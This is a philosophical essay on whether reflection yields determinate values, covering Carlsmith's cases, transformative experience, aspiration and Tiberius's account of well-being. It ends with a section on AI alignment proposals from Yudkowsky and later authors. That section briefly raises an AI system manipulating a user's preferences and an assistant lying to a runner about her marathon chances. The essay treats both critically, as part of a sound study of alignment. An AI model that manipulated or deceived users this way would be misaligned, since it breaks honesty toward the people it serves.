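Adaptive values cause more trouble for governments than between friends, because officials can't ask each citizen how she came by hers. Suppose that most women in a district sincerely say that schooling has no part in a good life for them or their daughters. A government that consulted only their personal welfare values might build a clinic and no girls' school. Haybron and Tiberius's proposal covers only policies that aim at well-being, so the government could still build the school on the ground that the girls have a right to it. Some of the girls would then probably come to value things their mothers never did, and two sisters in the same classroom might come to value different things.

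## Whether reflection leads to a single result

Two people with similar upbringings and schooling may both reflect well and come to value different things. A more puzzling case is one person who could reflect equally well in two different ways and end up with different values. Her reflection would then partly determine her values as well as reveal what she already values, and a theorist who defined her values as the result of her reflection would have to say which result.

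The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a traveller, Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she holds a ticket to San Francisco and will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers, she will swap San Francisco for New York, New York for Los Angeles, and Los Angeles for San Francisco, ending up with her original ticket and three dollars less. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about such losses, she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. But the losses only give her a reason to break the circle somewhere, and reversing any one of her three preferences would break it.

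| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |

Every city comes first in one ranking and last in another. All three rankings are coherent, and each keeps two of her three original preferences, so a rule to change as few preferences as possible doesn't help her choose among them.

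She might compare two of the cities and then compare the winner with the third. If she starts with New York and San Francisco, New York wins but then loses to Los Angeles. If she starts with San Francisco and Los Angeles, San Francisco wins but then loses to New York. Whichever city she leaves until last wins, so her choice depends on the order in which she compares them.

Francene could instead give up her weakest preference. If she would pay $50 to visit New York rather than San Francisco, $30 to visit San Francisco rather than Los Angeles, and only $10 to visit Los Angeles rather than New York, it seems natural to drop the last. That may be good enough for choosing a holiday. But Parfit's addict strongly craves something that doesn't matter to her, which is a reason to doubt that a preference's strength shows its importance. Francene's preference for Los Angeles might be weak because she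 rarely thinks about her brother there, and she might be ashamed of that.

### An alien adviser and a persuasive novel

Carlsmith uses such cases to question a view he had long found attractive. Like idealised-preference accounts, this view relies on a procedure for improving a person's attitudes, but it covers everything valuable relative to her, including what she wants for other people.

The idealising procedure would be easy to check if people were like a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in its program. An engineer could give the robot more knowledge and confirm that the goal stayed the same. But the engineer could also learn what the robot valued by reading the program, without idealising anything. People's desires, habits and principles are not so clearly laid out. Since idealised-preference accounts define a person's values as whatever the procedure produces, a theorist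 can't choose the procedure by asking whether it preserves those values.

Most idealised-preference accounts require the idealised person to be fully informed, which would take a mind far larger than ours. Rosati doubted that anyone could appreciate every life open to her. Joe Carlsmith imagines an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, and asks whether to trust him. The improved Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which carry out a computation he can't explain to the ordinary Joe. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the improved Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. The improved Joe may have seen something precious that the ordinary Joe can't understand, or he may have changed so much that his values are now alien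 to the ordinary Joe.

The same problem arises even when the improved self is less strange. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she thinks of it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had shown her something she had missed. If she has to read everything to become fully informed, she has to read this novel as well, and her verdict on it will depend on whether we ask her before or after she reads it.

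One test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If a speaker can convince an audience of anything, they have reason to distrust him. But people love their home towns partly because they grew up there, and would have loved other towns if they had grown up elsewhere. Few of us want to dismiss that love as manipulation. The test also gives no reason to distrust the novel's influence, which depends on its content.

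### Who chooses the procedure?

A theorist might choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks full information has some claim to special status here. If there are no facts about value apart from people's attitudes, someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world, so she can't put off a decision in the hope of finding out more. But she may still have to decide, and philosophers in Hume's tradition hold that facts alone can't determine what a person should want for its own sake. If so, that remains true however much she knows. The surgeon, for example, knows what both of her choices would be like and is still torn.

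The order in which people learn things may matter too. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have read Seneca later and found him cold. A fully informed self eventually reads every book, but the order may still matter, as it does for Francene, who considers all three cities whichever she starts with.

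Carlsmith also doubts that such a changed being should be given authority. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would hardly ask what the dog would want if it had a godlike mind and complete knowledge. People can reflect more than dogs can, but a theorist has to explain why that makes the godlike version of a person an authority on what she should value.

Theorists can narrow the results by also requiring empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood, but each requirement reflects a view about which states of mind deserve trust. Watson relied on the judgments people make in calm moments, and Carlsmith asks why those moments should count for more than heated ones. For example, a man might realise how much he values a friend only when he is furious at someone who has cheated her.

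The theorist could avoid imposing such views by letting the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure. If the person trusts calm reflection, calm reflection is the right test for her. This appeals to anyone who wants to judge people by their own standards, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to value. If so, telling her to use the best procedure to decide how to reflect wouldn't help, because she is divided about which procedure is best.

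It is also unclear why her views about reflection should overrule everything else she cares about, a worry that resembles Smith's objection to Lewis. If her favourite method would lead her to stop loving her children, she could reasonably abandon the method. Some people also trust bad methods, and this proposal would leave no grounds for criticising, for example, a man who wants to fix his opinions at twenty and never hear another argument.

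If a theorist rejects a way of reflecting because the person wouldn't want to reflect like that if he thought about it properly, the theorist is relying on the person's idealised attitudes and has to say how to idealise them. Answering "in the way he would choose if he were idealised" is circular. Approval after the fact isn't enough to justify the procedure, because anyone skilled enough to brainwash a woman into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

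Carlsmith considers adding more checks. Ten copies of a person might think for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. But a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and a million years might be better still. If the procedure only estimated what is valuable, we could stop when the estimate seemed good enough. If it defines what is valuable, however, the stopping point helps determine what is valuable, so an arbitrary stopping point makes the value partly arbitrary.

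### Choosing without a standard to match

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. Suppose a woman already has full information and asks what she should do. On a simple idealised-preference account, she should do whatever she would do with full information. Since she has it, this means only that whatever she chooses will be right. She can't decide by predicting her choice, because she still has to make it.

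Idealised selves can still be useful as advisers, whom a person can trust to different degrees. Carlsmith imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see other people's lives vividly, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He would be inclined to listen if the ghost told him not to do something. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self's values.

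Carlsmith may exaggerate how much the results of different procedures would differ. He accepts that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, whichever books they read first. He also accepts that some vagueness in a theory is acceptable, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person can have.

A more cautious approach is to proceed in small steps. A person first deals with something plainly wrong, such as exhaustion or fear, and then lets her slightly improved self decide what to do next. She never has to hand her life over all at once to a being she can't understand. But even an early step can favour one side of her over another. If a man who is torn between his ambition and his family begins by curing his anxiety, he may find that much of his ambition was anxiety. He may be glad to lose it,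 but the cure has already partly settled the conflict in his family's favour.

Some people would trust reflection anyway, because they think they have nothing to lose. They reason that if different procedures agree, they will learn something important, and if the procedures disagree, no result is better than another. This reasoning suits someone with few convictions about the question. A woman who has spent her life campaigning against torture has a great deal to lose by deferring to a procedure that might lead her to any view, including that torture is acceptable.

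Taylor objects to Sartre that nobody can escape a dilemma just by declaring that one side of it no longer counts, and this objection is also a problem for Carlsmith's conclusion. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary. He does point out that the person choosing isn't indifferent between the options, as someone picking one of two identical tins in a supermarket would be. His conclusion is more plausible if choice settles only what a person's existing concerns leave open. The surgeon already loves her father and her work, and her choice may make it true that one of them comes first.

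Theories based on a person's values have an advantage because a theorist can identify those values without first running a procedure. Maria's feelings, plans and judgements already show that she values the hospice. Reflection can show that this value rests on a mistake or conflicts with her love for her son. But Carlsmith's problem still arises when the standards for values conflict, as they do for Joe.

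### Learning to care about something new

Some experiences in ordinary life resemble Carlsmith's novel. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main real example is having a first child. In her imaginary example, a person's friends have all become vampires, and they say that they love it but that no human could understand. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because they now have vampires' values.

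An example with invented numbers shows why this makes it hard to choose. Suppose a woman rates a future without children at 8 out of 10 and a future with a child at 5. If she has a child, she will rate life with the child at 9 and a childless life at 3. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay as they are. Whichever she chooses, she will be glad of it. Her present ratings favour remaining childless by 3 points, and the ratings she would have as a mother favour the child by 6. But subtracting 3 from 6 assumes that both sets of ratings use the same scale, and that the ratings she would have as a mother should count in her decision now, even though she may never become one.

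Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The woman might have a child partly because she wants to find out, or remain childless because she doesn't. She can answer this question without predicting who she would become, which she has no way of doing. The suggestion works less well for changes that seem bad. Someone who joined a cult would also discover who she would become, but that is a poor reason to join.

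People usually have more time to acquire a value than Paul's examples suggest. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a class because she wants to love classical music and knows she doesn't yet. She may promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. If she only wanted the chocolate or a good grade, she would have no reason to keep listening once she had it. But she also hopes to hear something she can't hear now, and she regards her present reasons as a poor version of the ones she will have later. Callard calls this aspiration. The man who admires opera but never feels like listening to it would be aspiring if he started going, hoping to come to love it.

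Callard uses aspiration to solve a puzzle about self-creation. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she seems only to have worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, adopting it seems arbitrary. Callard answers that the aspirant judges her efforts by the value she is trying to acquire, so the standard comes from the person she is trying to become. This is an alternative to Carlsmith's account, in which the person chooses without a standard to match. A student learning to appreciate classical music, for example, is making herself into someone new, but she can do it badly, such as by learning to talk impressively about symphonies that still bore her.

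However, the altruist who becomes an egoist after reading the novel also thinks she used to be blind. Unlike the student, she wasn't trying to change her values, but people can also aspire to terrible ones. As a teenager, Derek may have worked hard to share his neo-Nazi friends' hatred, and thought his remaining sympathy for their victims was childish. An objectivist can say that music deserves such effort and hatred doesn't. A subjectivist can point out that the student makes progress by listening more closely, whereas Derek probably has to avoid learning much about the people he is trying to hate. That distinguishes the two in most real cases, but not if Derek could learn everything about these people and still hate them.

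Self-creation can happen through ordinary choices. Rosati's *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) starts from the observation that people have more desires than they have the money or time to satisfy, and that some pursuits become impossible as they age. A woman of twenty therefore has to decide which preferences to develop as well as which to satisfy, and so she partly chooses who to become. If she practises the cello for four hours a day, she will come to care about differences in tone that she can't yet hear, whereas if she goes climbing, she will come to care about other things. She can't keep both futures open by not deciding, because at sixty she will be too old for some of what she could have done at twenty.

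### How many good lives?

An account of well-being can accept that reflection has several possible results. Tiberius's account allows a person a set of roughly equally fulfilling lives, so a young woman who could do well in several careers isn't failing to discover the one she was meant for. Tiberius remarks in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that under desire theories, the best lives open to a person also change with her choices, although philosophers seldom notice that this makes the theories difficult to apply.

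Many questions about what is good for a person have definite answers even if no single life is best for her. We could call something definitely good for her if every life in her set includes it, definitely bad if it would rule out all of them, and otherwise open. Health and friendship will usually be definitely good, and severe anorexia definitely bad. A medical degree may be open, in which case the woman can make it good for her by coming to want to practise medicine. She can't make anorexia good for her in the same way.

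Francene's rankings settle much less, because no two of her cities appear in the same order in all three rankings. She can still be sure that she would rather visit any of these cities than a place she likes less than all of them. This lets her rule out worse places, which she may not need a theory to do, but it doesn't help her choose among the cities.

The choice about having a child differs from the choice of career because the two futures are not equal on either set of ratings. Tiberius's theory suggests judging each future by the values the woman would have in it. Life with a child then scores 9 and life without one scores 8, which is close enough for both to belong to her set. This verdict seems sensible, and it explains why many parents and many childless people can be right to think they chose well.

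But the same method would give a high score to a life in a cult that had thoroughly converted her, or to Bob's life after he took a pill to stop loving his family. To exclude these, the score has to depend on how a person would acquire her new values. The restriction that Bob's case suggested would help, since it allows her to give up a value only if her other values give her a reason to. Having a child needn't violate this restriction, since she can learn to love the child and still value her friends and her work, though she may have less time for them.

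So an account can accept a lot of indeterminacy about which good life a person should lead, but much less about which changes count as reflection. If conversion by a cult counted, almost anything could become good for a person. The altruist deciding whether to read the novel is a borderline case. Before she opens it, she can ask whether anything she now cares about gives her a reason to stop caring about other people. If nothing does, she can decline to read it without being closed-minded, just as a happily married man can decline to find out whether he could fall in love with someone else.

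### What humanity would want

Whether reflection has a single result also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help him wouldn't just hand him box A.

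Yudkowsky foresaw several of the problems that Carlsmith describes. He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, as Francene's do. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, for example because they depend on which book he reads first. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as he is now. The wishes of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self would be extremely hard to explain.

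Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious in all these cases. When humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the reasons are hard to understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should suspend its work or call a programmer.

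These precautions greatly reduce the danger of obeying an alien adviser and leave people some room to create themselves, but they don't solve the problem of choosing a procedure. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would want it to, and so to check first whether Fred wants a particular desire to count. If Fred's actual attitudes settle this, there is no explanation of why they should have authority over his other desires. If his improved attitudes settle it, the reasoning is circular again, because identifying them already requires a procedure. The programmers would also have to decide how sharply to discount distant wishes, which would reflect their own view of how far people should trust what they can't understand.

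Combining many people's wishes adds another difficulty. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. This protects minorities who care deeply about something, but it also favours fanatics, whose preferences are strong and clear too. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who disagree can often recognise the same change as a gain in wisdom, but agreement about single changes doesn't show that a series of them would lead everyone to the same values.

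Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the common assumption that an AI system should simply satisfy its user's preferences. Aiming at informed preferences helps when the user's preferences change only because she learns more. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or transformation, and the later ones may then be no more rational than the earlier ones. A system that serves her current preferences instead may manipulate those preferences. Combining the preferences of her past, present and future selves requires deciding how much weight to give each, as in the choice about having a child, and ignores what makes her one person rather than a series of moments.

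Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. A good assistant might tell the altruist what the novel does to its readers and let her decide, without knowing whether the altruist or the egoist is her true self. This avoids the need to find an endpoint of reflection. But the negotiators will rely on their actual values, which may be mistaken, and someone has to decide who takes part.

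*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent result. It argues that AI systems should help people flourish, but proposes letting users and communities decide what to aim for. A user could, for example, authorise a system to help her act on her higher-order goals instead of her immediate wishes. This respects her choices, but it gives her higher-order goals an authority that they may not deserve. For instance, a woman with anorexia might ask the system to help her resist her hunger.

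Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would prevent some such results by requiring every system, at a minimum, to be competent and to pursue its users' goals only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, they would let systems adapt to different values rather than follow "a privileged guess at humanity's final values". They worry that negotiated norms could endorse the negotiators' bad values.

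Kazeev and Phan defend their standard by arguing that achieving almost any set of goals requires accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules. They call this an objectivity of means and not of ends. The argument supports accuracy well, since even Yudkowsky's procedure requires people to know more, but it is weaker support for honesty. Kazeev and Phan would forbid a system to deceive people even if idealised humanity approved of the deception. For example, a runner might train harder if an assistant exaggerated her chances of finishing a marathon, and be grateful for the lie afterwards. If the assistant should still tell her the truth, honesty can't matter only as a means to her goals.
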